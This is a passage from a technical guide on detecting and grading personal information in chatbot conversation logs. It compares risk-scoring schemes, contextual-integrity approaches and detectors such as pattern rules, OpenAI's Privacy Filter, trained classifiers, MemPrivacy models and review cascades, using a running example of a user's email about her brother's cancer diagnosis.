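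Fixed rules then combine the three scores. The risk is low if the highest score is 2 or lower, medium if it is 3, and high if it is 4. The risk rises to critical if the exposure score is at least 3 and either the sensitivity score is 4 or the information is about someone's health or about a minor.

The scores in the first four rows below are from Mollaeefar and colleagues' own examples. The last two rows apply their definitions to Daniel's diagnosis. The identifiability score is 3 because anyone who knows the family can tell who "Daniel, brother of Maria Ortega" is.

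| Disclosure | Sensitivity | Identifiability | Exposure | Risk | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I need help understanding SSN format" | 4 | 4 | 1 | High | 16 |
| "My SSN is 123-45-6789" | 4 | 4 | 4 | Critical | 64 |
| A user's work email address | 2 | 4 | 4 | High | 32 |
| A 50-year-old man's medicines and symptoms | 4 | 1 | 4 | Critical | 16 |
| Daniel's diagnosis, in a publicly shared chat | 4 | 3 | 4 | Critical | 48 |
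| Daniel's diagnosis, in the provider's own log | 4 | 3 | 3 | Critical | 36 |

The question about the format of a Social Security number is rated high risk, the same as a real email address, although the user disclosed nothing. The highest score decides the result, so the sensitivity of the subject counts in full even when exposure is at its minimum. Mollaeefar and colleagues use the pair of examples to show that only a real value can be rated critical, and the rules work on that point. But a team that reviewed every message rated high would read many from programmers building web forms. A rule that an exposure score of 1 always means low risk would fix this.

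Multiplying all three scores doesn't solve the problem. As the last column shows, it puts the format question level with the man who described his medicines and symptoms, because his identifiability score of 1 pulls down his total just as the low exposure score does for the question. Any formula that lets a low score offset a high one has the same flaw. Some privacy professionals use a similar method, and one interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) always multiplies impact by likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5. *UnPII* (2026) describes a more adjustable version, a risk index between 0 and 1 that combines weighted factors such as uniqueness, potential harm and linkability, and rises when several items appear together. Each organisation sets the weights itself and can give a factor no weight at all. This makes the index easy to fit to a company's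 policy, but figures from companies with different weights can't be compared directly.

The published results also suggest that the model did not always follow the rules. A real value in a public chat has an exposure score of 4, so its risk should be at least high. Yet the model rated 7,327 of the 9,623 issues (76%) low. Mollaeefar and colleagues describe these as mostly isolated quasi-identifiers and references to public figures. The model may have treated a named city as a mere reference, or it may have set the final level without combining the scores. The three experts who checked 200 conversations marked issues and categories but did not score risk, so their check can't determine the cause. A team that adopts the scheme should use the model only to assign the three scores and a few lines of code to combine them.

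The scores can also be inconsistent. The scale rates email addresses 4 for identifiability, but the model gave a small fitness business's email address a 2.

Mollaeefar and colleagues left out religion, race, political opinion and sexual orientation as categories. They argue that people rarely disclose these directly and more often reveal them through context, and that judging whether a conversation reveals somebody's politics is too subjective to be reliable. Judging from context is difficult, but a model could mark plain statements such as "I'm gay" or "as a Muslim" as easily as a diagnosis. The scheme also doesn't cover some of the facts that European law protects most strictly.

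Separate scores are most useful where people often discuss sensitive subjects without disclosing personal information, as in programming help or legal questions. They also help identify what would reduce a risk. For example, removing both names from Maria's message would lower the identifiability of Daniel's diagnosis but leave its sensitivity at 4. The combined rating would stay critical because the rule for health information does not depend on identifiability, so storing all three scores with it is useful.

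### One grade for a whole text

Sometimes a team only needs to know which conversations deserve a closer look. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, tested a five-point scale that gives a whole text one grade:

1. Harmless: no private information and no identifiers of any kind.
2. Mostly not private: perhaps some indirect identifiers, but little that is sensitive.
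3. Somewhat private: some identifiers, and somewhat personal.
4. Very private: several identifiers, and clearly personal.
5. Extremely private: highly sensitive information that clearly should not become public.

The researchers took 250 texts from ten public collections, including blogs, company emails, medical questions, Reddit confessions and restaurant reviews. Thirteen language models rated every text five times, and 677 people from 45 countries rated 20 texts each, which gave each text about 55 human ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

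Participants agreed only modestly, with an overall alpha of 0.39. The average over pairs was higher, at 0.54, but that figure is not very reliable because any two participants had fewer than two texts in common on average. Participants' comments help explain the disagreement. Some looked for names and places, some went by the topic, and some imagined how embarrassed the writer would be. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Another found mental health more private than reviews. Suppose both rated an unsigned post by someone whose obsessive-compulsive disorder makes them feel like a burden on their husband. The first would presumably choose 1, and the second 4 or 5. The scale encourages this split because its descriptions mix how identifiable a person is with how sensitive the facts are, which Mollaeefar and colleagues score separately.

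The models matched the average human rating closely. For each of the ten collections, at least one model's average came within 0.1 of the human average. The models agreed much less with individual people, about as much as two people agreed with each other. This doesn't mean the models are better judges than people, because averaging over 55 raters smooths out individual quirks. A sensible human rater would probably also match the average better than they match another rater.

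Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models tend to rate texts as more private than people do, with an average of 2.6 against 2.4. Much of that gap comes from the smallest models. One with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 3.6, while six of the thirteen, including three from OpenAI, averaged slightly less than the human raters. The two smallest models also agreed little with each other, with an alpha of 0.13, compared with 0.84 among the seven commercial models. The human ratings cost £2,031, and the models' ratings cost less than $20.

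However, a team that sends its logs to a commercial model for grading discloses them to another company. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large one's answers. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, graded about 200,000 texts from the same ten collections, excluding the 250 that people had rated. The researchers then trained several small models on those grades. The best had about 150 million parameters, small enough to run on a team's own machines.

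On texts it had not seen, this model gave the same grade as Mistral Large 3 in 74.9% of cases, and most of its errors in the middle of the scale were off by one grade. Its alpha with the average human rating was 0.737, slightly above the large model's 0.716. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that training on many examples may have smoothed out some of the noise in the large model's grades, but with only 250 test texts the difference could easily be due to chance. A model with 17 million parameters had an alpha of 0.708.

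The model grades sensitive texts, the ones a screener most needs to find, less reliably than harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.5% for harmless texts, between 58% and 64% for grades 2 to 4, and 68.6% for grade 5. A team that sent reviewers only the texts the model graded 5 would miss a good share of the true grade 5 texts. Sending those graded 4 as well would catch most of them, but reviewers would have more to read.

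Loiseau and colleagues also used the model to grade 555 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights before and after blacking out personal details. The average grade was 3.25 for the originals, 2.91 without direct identifiers, and 1.39 with quasi-identifiers also removed. Blacking out 30% of the words at random raised the average to 3.56, so blacking out text does not by itself lower the grade. But the model also graded a quarter of the original judgments harmless, although they contained about three direct identifiers each on average. Its training data was all in English and included nothing like court judgments, or like chat logs with their pasted documents and code. Before relying on such a model, a team should compare its grades with human ones on a sample of its own logs.

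Maria's message would probably get a 5, since it has her full name, her brother's cancer and a secret key. From the grade, a reviewer would know to look at the message, but not which words to remove or that the worst disclosure is about someone else. A single grade can, however, reflect the combined sensitivity of small facts spread across several passages, which the MemPrivacy prompt cannot do. Single grades are therefore useful for sorting large collections, deciding which conversations to keep out of a training set, and comparing a log before and after cleaning. Anthropic uses a scale of this general kind to audit Clio, its tool for studying Claude conversations.

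### Judging the flow of information

The schemes so far treat sensitivity as a property of the text. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity instead defines privacy as information moving between people in ways that fit the norms of its setting. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) lists the five things that define a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor during a check-up creates a proper flow. Passing the same words on to the patient's employer would breach the norms of that setting.

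Daniel's diagnosis is part of several information flows. In the email, his sister Maria is discussing his own illness with him, and nobody could object. When she pastes the email into a chatbot, the provider also receives the diagnosis, which Daniel might or might not mind. If a contractor reads the conversation to check its quality, a stranger learns the diagnosis, and a published dataset would make it public. Under the MemPrivacy standard, the diagnosis is PL3 in every case.

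Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that protecting fixed types of information misses this point. They also argue that following the law is not enough, since a legal act, such as photographing a stranger on a train, can still violate someone's privacy. They would also object to many attempts to build the theory into software. Most of the nine projects they reviewed used it to measure leaks of sensitive data, to share as little as possible or to check compliance with rules, rather than to judge whether a flow of information was appropriate.

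A system that did so would need information about what people consider appropriate. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of the respondents, 82% called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They ranked these conversations as more sensitive than the contents of their emails and their religious or political views, but less sensitive than phone calls, text messages and their health. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% about personal finances and 27% about mental health.

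Each participant also read 30 short scenarios in which somebody obtained their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had agreed or been told, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether personal information had been removed. Participants rated how appropriate each use was, from 0 to 100, and how much it would concern them.

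The recipient made no detectable difference to ratings of appropriateness. Ratings for a big technology company, an insurer, a government agency, a charity and two kinds of university researcher all fell within 1.3 points of those for a hospital. Purpose, location and the kind of conversation had no clear effect either. Ratings fell by about 4 points when nobody had told the user about the collection, by 2 when personal information was left in the conversations, and by 1.4 when the conversations were not anonymous. Even with consent, anonymity and personal information removed, the estimated rating for a hospital was only 41, below the midpoint, so participants on average did not consider any of these recipients acceptable.

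This result is awkward for contextual integrity, which gives the recipient a central place. Tran and colleagues point out that the details that did matter are all conditions on the flow, another of the theory's five elements. They also accept that they may have missed real effects. The median participant finished the whole survey in 17 and a half minutes, and so spent at most 35 seconds on each scenario, which had seven changing details. In every scenario, an institution obtained a user's conversations in bulk. None compared a sister with an employer, the kind of contrast on which the theory rests. The results therefore apply more to sharing logs than to sharing facts like Daniel's diagnosis. They do support screening, since removing personal information was one of the few things that made people more comfortable, if only slightly.

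Models also cannot easily substitute for asking the people concerned. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine models background on 1,000 participants from five earlier studies, including the one by Tran and colleagues, and asked them to predict each person's answers about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. Models' judgments of what a setting allows can also change with small variations, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes.

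People who use fixed levels can object that this approach requires knowing who will read a log, which the person screening it often doesn't. The same file may go to a safety reviewer this month and a research team next year, and nobody can know in advance who would receive a leak. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that an analysis that leaves out any of the five elements is inconclusive. Fixed levels avoid this problem by assuming a bad recipient. The PL3 test, for example, is based on the harm that a leak or unlawful use would do. That assumption is about right for a stolen database but too strict for Maria's email.

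The reply is weaker when a team copies a log for a particular purpose, because the team then knows who will read the copy and can decide what that reader needs. A reviewer checking whether the chatbot handled Maria's request well needs the email's wording but not her key or either name. Teams can combine the two methods by storing each passage's level and setting the highest level that each kind of recipient may see.

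Judging the flow is most practical when an assistant has to send something to somebody on a user's behalf. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a prompt that makes an agent work out who will read a message before drafting it, and then leave out whatever doesn't suit that reader. The prompt includes a warning, for example, that every invitee can see a calendar event's description, including people outside the company. In simulated conversations in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), language models playing people with private information gave it to those who were entitled to it and needed it, but still gave it to some who were not entitled.

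*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) uses another prompt, which has a model judge a request using all five elements but tells it to assume that the information is always about the user. A model following that instruction would apply the norms for Maria's own health information to Daniel's diagnosis, as if the decision to share it were hers alone.

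## Finding the passages: pattern rules, small classifiers and language models

After a team settles on its levels, it needs a detector to find the passages they apply to. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) distinguishes pattern rules, small classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and large language models that follow instructions. They fail in different ways. A rule can catch Maria's key but not the mention of her brother's cancer, while a language model can recognise the cancer but may skip a name in the middle of a long transcript. Many systems therefore combine two kinds. The log also needs some preparation before detection.

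### Preparing the log

Mollaeefar and colleagues screened the conversations for *Chatbot Confessions* on a single machine, and their preparation is a useful template. They first removed everything except the users' messages, assuming that the chatbot's replies contained nothing sensitive.

That assumption is reasonable for counting what people disclose, but not for cleaning a log. When the chatbot rewrites Maria's email, its reply repeats Daniel's biopsy result and the day his chemotherapy starts. The test conversations in MemPrivacy-Bench, the labelled chats that Chen and colleagues generated, contain 6,337 user messages and as many replies. Private details appear in 10,234 of these 12,674 messages, so even if every user message contains some, at least 3,897 replies (about three in five) do too. The rate is probably lower in real logs, because Chen and colleagues deliberately made their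 conversations dense with private details.

A team that plans to store or publish a log should therefore screen both sides of the conversation. Searching the replies for every value found in the user's turns takes little computation, but it misses rewording. A reply could mention "your brother's cancer" even if Maria never typed "cancer". The chatbot's turns also help identify what the user typed. If the chatbot asks for a phone number and the user types only digits, the question is the best clue to what the digits are.

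The next step is to split long conversations, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Chatbot Confessions* split conversations of more than 20,000 characters into 15,000-character pieces, cutting only between messages and letting neighbouring pieces overlap. The model read each piece separately, and software then combined the results, keeping every category found in any piece and the highest risk score. This method keeps every false alarm along with every correct finding. Also, if a user gives their name in the first piece and a diagnosis in the fourth, the model never reads the two together.

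They also replaced obvious identifiers before the model read anything. Pattern rules found access tokens, financial numbers and contact details, and software swapped each one for a code computed from the value, so the same value always got the same code. This kept real values out of error messages, temporary files and shared notes. It wasn't needed to protect the data from an outside company, because the model ran on their own machine. A team that copies the method should mix a secret key into the calculation, since otherwise anyone could compute the codes for all possible phone numbers and look for a match. The model can't easily correct a mistaken replacement, though, because it never sees the original.

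The model was gpt-oss:20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, running on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. It took about 219 hours to process 100,342 conversations. At that rate, WildChat's million conversations would take about three months. Another 2,285 conversations were dropped because the model returned malformed output, the file contained corrupted characters or the text was too short. Researchers doing a survey can ignore these losses, but a team cleaning a log should treat such conversations as unscreened and hold them back.

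Smaller detectors can run on the user's own device, before the text reaches a provider. Groot and Coristine (2026), in *Introducing Rampart*, describe a filter from the US government's National Design Studio that removes personal information from messages inside the web browser. Nuñez (2026), in *Your files stay put*, reports that an agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, can hand the confidential parts of a task to a model on the user's Mac while cloud models do the rest. This approach still depends on detection, because the confidential parts have to be identified first.

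### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes the format of a value, and software marks every stretch of text that matches it. For an email address, the format is roughly a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Programmers usually write these rules as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns.

Some rules add a validity check. A rule for payment card numbers, for example, can apply the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. For a valid card number, the total is a multiple of 10. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, while 1234 5678 9012 3456 gives 64 and fails. The check rejects about nine in ten random strings of digits.

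However, a checksum can't show what a number is for. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give the example "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", which has the right shape and passes the checksum but is not a card number. A strict checksum would also miss a real card number with one mistyped digit, even though the person has disclosed nearly all of it. Hsu and Berlin therefore recommend marking any number that the text presents as a card number and leaving the checksum to a later step. Rules can also require a nearby word such as "passport" or "card", which helps with numbers that have no distinctive shape.

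Rules are fast and predictable, need little compute, and work best for emails, card numbers and other identifiers with a fixed format. They can't find names or illnesses from format alone. A rule written to catch Maria's key, "demo-4471", also marks "room-1204" and misses a key in any other format.

Presidio, the Microsoft tool that WildChat's curators used, combines rules with a general name recogniser. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it with default settings on maths tutoring transcripts from two companies. Presidio found 82% of the personal details in one set and 91% in the other, but only 15% and 30% of what it marked was correct. Much of the rest was lesson content. A team that adapted the rules to its own material would probably get better results, but it would still need another method to interpret context.

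### Classifiers that label each token

A token classifier splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and labels each one. Software then joins the labelled tokens into spans. Older versions, known as named-entity recognisers, mark the people, places and organisations in news stories. Newer ones also have labels for private information.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, is a well-documented example. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token. It then replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that scores labels, and changed the model so that it used the text on both sides of each token. Finally, it trained the model on public and synthetic texts with labelled private details, using a larger model to supply missing labels. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about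 50 million for each token, which keeps it fast. It labels a whole text in one pass rather than writing out an answer token by token.

It has eight categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Private person | Names of private individuals, and usernames that identify them |
| Private address | Specific locations linked to a person |
| Private email | Personal addresses, or addresses that identify a private person |
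| Private phone | Numbers associated with a private person |
| Private URL | Web or IP addresses meant for a private audience or identifying a private person |
| Private date | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person |
| Account number | Card, bank and other account numbers |
| Secret | Passwords, keys and other credentials, but not sample values |

Each of the eight categories has four labels, for a token that begins a span, continues it, ends it or forms a whole span. With one more label for ordinary text, there are 33 labels in total. A decoder then chooses the best valid sequence of labels for the text. For example, the model might give "Maria" a 60% chance of beginning a name, a 10% chance of being a whole name and a 30% chance of being ordinary text. It might give "Ortega" a 45% chance of ending a name and a 50% chance of being ordinary text. Choosing the most likely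 label for each word separately would begin a name and never end it. The decoder compares only valid sequences. A one-word name followed by ordinary text scores 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and ordinary text twice scores 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Beginning and ending a name scores highest, at 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27, so the decoder marks "Maria Ortega" as one name.

Six settings change how readily the decoder starts, continues and ends spans. If a setting halved the score of every sequence that starts a span, the full name would score 0.135, the ordinary-text sequence would score higher, and Maria's name would stay in the log. Adjusting the settings in the other direction makes the decoder mark more text, which raises recall but lowers precision. A team preparing a public dataset would normally choose high recall, while one that wants to study the text may accept more misses.

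On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic test collection, the model had 98% recall and 94% precision, counted by token. OpenAI's other tests show how much it relies on context. The company wrote short English examples with a clue before the private value ("This is my home landline number"), after it, or not at all. Recall varied widely:

| Kind of value | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
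| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Account number | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Password or key | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

The last column matters for chat logs because users often paste a password or an address with no explanation. The model also made errors on unusual formatting. It found about two thirds of values whose digits were spelled out as words. When people spelled out letters in the phonetic alphabet, only 27% of what it marked was correct, partly because words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names.

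The model can also miss sensitive information when the clue that identifies it is far away. In one test, a user explains that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew, which OpenAI attributes to a lack of such examples in training. The architecture also limits how far away a clue can be. Although the model accepts 128,000 tokens at once, in each of its eight layers a token can draw only on the 128 tokens on either side, so a clue more than 1,024 tokens away can't affect the label.

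OpenAI also warns that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon names and new types of credential, and can wrongly mark public places, sample keys and random-looking strings. It says the model does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and advises human review for medical, legal, financial and similar text. A team can't add a category without training the model further. The masked sample email in OpenAI's announcement also questionably hides the date of a product launch, which doesn't identify a private person.

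Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model independently on 32 public datasets. It did much better than Presidio on synthetic personal data (F1 of 86% against 43%) and on invented medical questions (46% against 27%). It did best on emails and phone numbers and worse on addresses and names. On most private-data tests, it found 70% to 85% of the items, but only 31% to 54% of its marks counted as correct. Some of the apparent errors come from how the datasets were labeled. The medical and legal dataset labels only information about the person writing, so a detector that marked Daniel's name there would lose precision.

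Uppala also trained an older general-purpose classifier on labelled examples. It overtook the untuned Privacy Filter after about 500 examples of English synthetic data and about 1,000 medical ones. The comparison somewhat favoured the older model, which got credit for any overlap with the right passage, while Privacy Filter had to match the passage's exact boundaries. Even with all the medical training examples, the older model reached only 48%. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of the same medical and legal collection, its F1 rose from 55% to 96%. OpenAI counted tokens and Uppala counted spans, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a team with a few hundred labelled texts should try tuning Privacy Filter before replacing it.

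GLiNER models take the category names as input along with the text, so a team can add a category such as "diagnosis" without retraining, though longer lists of categories slow them down. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* has nine categories, including one for other personal information, and also scores how sensitive the whole conversation is. It accepts at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so longer chats need splitting.

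### Training on one written standard

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and public datasets disagree on what to label. Hsu and Berlin of Cisco found that one popular dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 kinds of identifier, covering what belongs, what evidence the text must contain, which characters to mark and how to handle hard cases. They then used GPT-5 Mini to relabel about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets according to these definitions.

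They used the result to train a detector with 141 million parameters. One part predicts which kinds of identifier the text contains, and another marks the spans. Software keeps a span only if the first part also predicted its kind. This check removes many lookalikes, so the second part can mark spans more freely.

For their main test, Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that, for each kind of identifier, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 WildChat conversations. Their small model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the test collections' original labels. The only categories it shares with Privacy Filter are emails and phone numbers. It found slightly more emails than Privacy Filter on both collections, but more phone numbers on one and fewer on the other. It took a median of 20 milliseconds per text, compared with 174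 for Privacy Filter, and used about a twentieth of the memory.

The new labels aren't always better. When Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to judge a sample of disagreements on the collection with the passport example, the models chose the new labels only 68% and 72% of the time. The limit on false alarms also allows many errors when an identifier is rare. It permits up to 100 wrongly flagged conversations in 100,000 for each kind of identifier. If only 50 of those 100,000 conversations contained a passport number, a detector could find them all and two thirds of the conversations it flagged could still be false alarms.

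The detector covers card, bank, passport, phone and similar numbers, plus email and IP addresses. Its main limit is that it doesn't cover names, street addresses, passwords or health information, so it would find nothing in Maria's message.

### Language models that follow instructions

A prompted language model can cover nearly any kind of information a team can describe. The team gives it the written standard and the text, and asks for a list of passages with a type for each. Software then finds each passage in the original. The basic prompt in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), for example, lists 17 categories and asks for every instance in a machine-readable format.

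Mollaeefar and colleagues' pipeline applied pattern rules first, then a prompted model. The prompt listed 44 types of private detail and included instructions to look for things that rules miss, such as a health problem mentioned in passing, an employer or an implied location. The model also had to judge whether several minor details together could identify someone. Editing the prompt is enough to change these criteria, with no new training.

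Uppala's results suggest that this approach works better on medical questions than on text full of neatly formatted identifiers. On medical questions, GPT-4o, by then an old model, had an F1 of 70%, compared with 46% for Privacy Filter. On synthetic data full of such identifiers, GPT-4o had only 54% and Privacy Filter had 86%. GPT-4o found many details outside Privacy Filter's eight categories but often got the exact boundaries wrong.

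Some errors occur only with models that write out their answers. The model may change a quotation, returning "starts chemo on Monday" when Maria wrote "chemotherapy", so the software can't find the passage. If a name occurs several times but the answer lists it once, the software needs a rule for whether to mark every occurrence. The answer may also be malformed. Teams need a check that catches these failures, or a conversation that wasn't properly screened can look clean.

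Long texts are harder still. Zhang and colleagues asked a model with four billion parameters to list the personal details in whole tutoring transcripts, without training it for the task. It found 54% of them in transcripts under 2,000 characters, but only 11% in those over 20,000. The 15,000-character pieces in *Chatbot Confessions* are long by that standard, though that study used a larger model. Length can't explain every miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 39% of the details in one company's ordinary transcripts, but 94% in a specially chosen set from the same company, even though those transcripts were longer on average.

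### Small language models trained for the task

Training can give a language model small enough to run locally much of a large one's flexibility. Chen and colleagues trained three versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The resulting MemPrivacy models read a message and write out each private passage with its level and type.

For training data, the researchers invented 160 users and generated 26,016 turns of conversation between them and an assistant, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed labels, and a round of automated correction resolved differences between their labels. In the first stage of training, the small models learned to reproduce the corrected labels.

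The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on another 1,000 examples. The model wrote several answers to each input, and software calculated each answer's F1 score. An answer's reward was the number of standard deviations its score was above or below the average of all the answers to that input. If four answers scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards would be about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and training would make the first answer more likely and the last less likely. A penalty kept the model close to its behaviour after the first stage.

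Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which raised the largest model's F1 from 59.3% to 85.6%. The second stage added 0.3 points for the largest model and 1.6 points for the smallest.

Chen and colleagues compared their models with others on conversations from 40 further invented users, and on the sample from PersonaMem-v2, whose conversations they had not generated themselves:

| Detector | F1 on MemPrivacy-Bench | Seconds | F1 on PersonaMem-v2 | Seconds |
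|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 35.5% | 0.34 | 85.3% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 59.3% | 2.72 | 86.4% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 4.62 | 88.1% | 3.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 75.0% | 96.14 | 92.2% | 39.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 32.87 | 86.6% | 29.21 |
| MemPrivacy-0.6B | 84.7% | 1.63 | 93.4% | 0.43 |
| MemPrivacy-4B | 86.0% | 2.05 | 94.5% | 0.44 |

The first score favors the MemPrivacy models, which were trained on conversations produced by the same process as the test and labeled to the same standard. Privacy Filter has no category for health, religion, private messages or business secrets, so it would have missed many of the passages even if it had worked perfectly. Almost half of the test items are PL3, the level that includes most of these. The score also depends on assigning the right level, which Privacy Filter doesn't do. Chen and colleagues point to Privacy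 Filter's eight broad categories and its weakness on Chinese conversation as reasons for its low score.

The general models also had a small advantage, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the test labels that people later corrected. They still scored well below the MemPrivacy models, which suggests that a prompt alone didn't teach them all of the standard's conventions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have since had successors, so the gap may have changed.

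On PersonaMem-v2, the MemPrivacy models' lead over Privacy Filter shrinks from 50 points to 9, and their lead over the best general model is only about 2. Even this test isn't independent, because the researchers applied their own standard to it. Only 1,085 of its 5,041 messages contain anything to mark, so much of each score may reflect messages where the right answer was to mark nothing. Neither Uppala nor Hsu and Berlin tested the MemPrivacy models, so the models' advantage under another standard or on real chat logs is unknown.

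The MemPrivacy models are meant for phones and laptops, but the researchers timed them on a data-centre graphics card, so they would run more slowly on an ordinary device. Still, a detector that takes about two seconds is far more practical for a large log than one that takes 33 seconds.

Here is what each approach should mark in Maria's message, if it followed its own definitions perfectly:

| Passage | Pattern rules | Privacy Filter | Hsu and Berlin's detector | MemPrivacy models |
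|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria Ortega" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Daniel" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "biopsy was positive" | No | No | No | Yes |
| "starts chemotherapy on Monday" | No | "Monday" at most | No | Yes |
| "demo-4471" | Yes, with a rule for that format | Perhaps not, if it looks like a sample key | No | Yes |

The last row differs because Privacy Filter's definition excludes sample keys, while the MemPrivacy standard treats a doubtful key as real. Neither definition is wrong, but a team that cares most about leaked credentials should add a rule for the key formats its own services use.

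### Where a span starts and ends

A detector can find the right detail but mark the wrong stretch of text. A common rule, used by MemPrivacy, is to mark the smallest fragment that contains the sensitive fact. Hsu and Berlin's definitions also leave out the words around a value, and *PII-Bench* (2025) asked its human participants for minimal spans.

With health facts, the risk is that the detector marks too short a span. If it marked only "positive" in Maria's message, Daniel's biopsy would still appear in the log, and if it marked only "Monday", so would the chemotherapy.

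Boundary errors are common with passwords and keys. On a collection of code files with real credentials, Privacy Filter had a recall of 96.5% by token. Its F1 was 84% by token, but only 62% when a span had to match exactly. According to OpenAI, the model often detected part of a credential but marked a different start or end than the labels did. A few leftover characters from a long random key may do no harm, but leaving half of a short password visible makes the rest much easier to guess. Software can reduce this risk by extending the marked span to the nearest space or quotation mark, though this sometimes removes a little too much.

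Spans can also overlap. A web address may contain an IP address, and an American's Social Security number may also be their tax number. If software replaces both spans separately, the second replacement may go in the wrong place. Merging the spans first and keeping the higher of the two levels is safer.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

A detector that needs little compute but flags too many passages can work well if a better detector checks what it flags. Zhang and colleagues built such a cascade for tutoring transcripts, where "Riemann" may refer to a student or to the mathematician Riemann sums are named after. The cascade runs entirely on local machines.

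In the first stage, two small classifiers scan the transcript, and any passage that either one marks becomes a candidate for redaction. Rules detect emails, phone numbers and other formatted identifiers, which are removed without further review. In the second stage, a language model reads each remaining candidate with the surrounding dialogue and the speaker's role, and outputs only "redact" or "keep". Zhang and colleagues trained this model on candidates with the target "redact" if they overlapped a passage that humans had labelled, and "keep" otherwise.

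They tested the system on 200 ordinary transcripts and on 130 that they had chosen because real students' names appeared alongside names from the lesson. The scores are F1, averaged over the two companies:

| System | Ordinary transcripts | Confusable names |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, default settings | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading whole transcripts | 70.6% | 87.3% |
| One small classifier | 93.6% | 75.0% |
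| Cascade, reviewer with 4 billion parameters | 94.3% | 75.3% |
| Cascade, reviewer with 31 billion parameters | 95.8% | 93.2% |

On the ordinary transcripts, the cascade was only about two points better than one well-trained classifier. Its main benefit was in handling confusable names, and that required the larger reviewer. A team should look at its own false alarms before building a second stage. If they are mostly strings that only look like phone numbers, a better rule may be enough.

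Small differences in these results mean little. On one company's ordinary transcripts, recall rose from 97.0% to 97.8% after the larger model's review, although discarding candidates can't raise recall and the reviewer could do nothing else. The researchers presumably counted or ran the two stages slightly differently. Names made up 81% and 99% of the labelled items in the two companies' ordinary test transcripts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the system detects mentions of illnesses or money.

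Cascades can also save a lot of time. At the speeds in Chen and colleagues' first test, Privacy Filter would need about four days to read a million messages one after another, and MemPrivacy-4B about 24 days. If Privacy Filter read everything and passed a tenth to MemPrivacy-4B, the total would be a little over six days. Hsu and Berlin intend their detector to scan all traffic first and leave a smaller set for slower models. Zhang and colleagues suggest also having people check the cases where the reviewer has low confidence.

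But the second stage checks only what the first one passes on. If a team used Privacy Filter to choose candidates from Maria's message, the reviewer would get the two names and perhaps the key, but not the biopsy, because Privacy Filter has no category that covers health. The first stage therefore needs a way to flag health details, such as a GLiNER model with "diagnosis" and "medical treatment" among its categories. The team should also send the reviewer a random sample of unflagged messages to find out what the first stage misses.

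## Recognising names and deciding whose they are

To label the names in Maria's message, a detector has to recognise "Maria Ortega" and "Daniel" as people's names and work out that only one of them is the user's. If it misses a name, the name stays in the log. If it assigns a name to the wrong person, facts can be misattributed too, and an assistant that keeps notes might treat Maria as the one with cancer.

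### Names that look like something else

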